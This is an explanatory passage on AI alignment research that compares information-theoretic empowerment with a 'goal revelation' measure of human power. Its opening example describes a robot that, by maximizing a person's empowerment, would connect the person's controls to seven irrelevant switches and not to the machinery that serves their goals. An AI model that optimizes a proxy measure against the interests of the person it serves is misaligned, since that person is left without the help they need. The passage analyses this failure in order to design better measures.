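*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that is supposed to help a person who has one of four goals. The robot can connect the person's controls either to the machinery for reaching the goals or to a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the machinery, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore connect the controls to the board.

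One response is to leave irrelevant distinctions out of the sensor's readings, as Klyubin and colleagues did with the box, but someone then has to decide which distinctions are relevant. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) reaches a similar result about an agent that can set a large but irrelevant variable, and proposes a measure that counts only the relevant distinctions that the agent can both predict and control.

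Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include the goals directly in their measure, *goal revelation*. Like Wentworth, they draw a goal at random, then calculate the mutual information between the goal and the resulting history. Goal revelation is 0 bits for the board and 2 bits for the useful machinery, the maximum for four goals. They prove that it cannot exceed the empowerment of the person pursuing the goals.

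Varying the goal also answers the worry about an agent that has settled on one plan. If an agent always walks to the same cell, its actions don't vary, so like the set point of a fixed thermostat, they have 0 bits of specificity for the outcome. Using the capacity instead gives the agent 3.70 bits on the open grid, but an agent that wandered aimlessly would get the same figure. If we vary the goal over the 13 cells and the agent always gets there, the goal itself has 3.70 bits of specificity for the final cell. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when an agent pursues each goal without any randomness, all the influence of its actions is information about its goal. The language-model experiments on grids and puzzles also used a random goal for each run, so even a model that always took the same route to a given goal could take different actions from the same state.

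Goal revelation still doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds. Suppose a device with two goals delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each choice delivers the other goal, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, although the user now never gets what they want. Any measure based on mutual information has this limitation, because renaming the settings doesn't change the mutual information.

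Success does guarantee some revelation, however. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can deduce from the 90% success rate alone that goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation agree more often without such rewiring or useless switches, but not reliably. In 50,000 simulated situations with eight actions and five possible goals, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits. When the researchers compared situations in groups of 50, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 58% of the groups.

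They therefore base their guarantees on how likely the person is to achieve each goal. This requires a list of candidate goals and a model of how the person would pursue them, both of which Klyubin and colleagues had hoped to do without.
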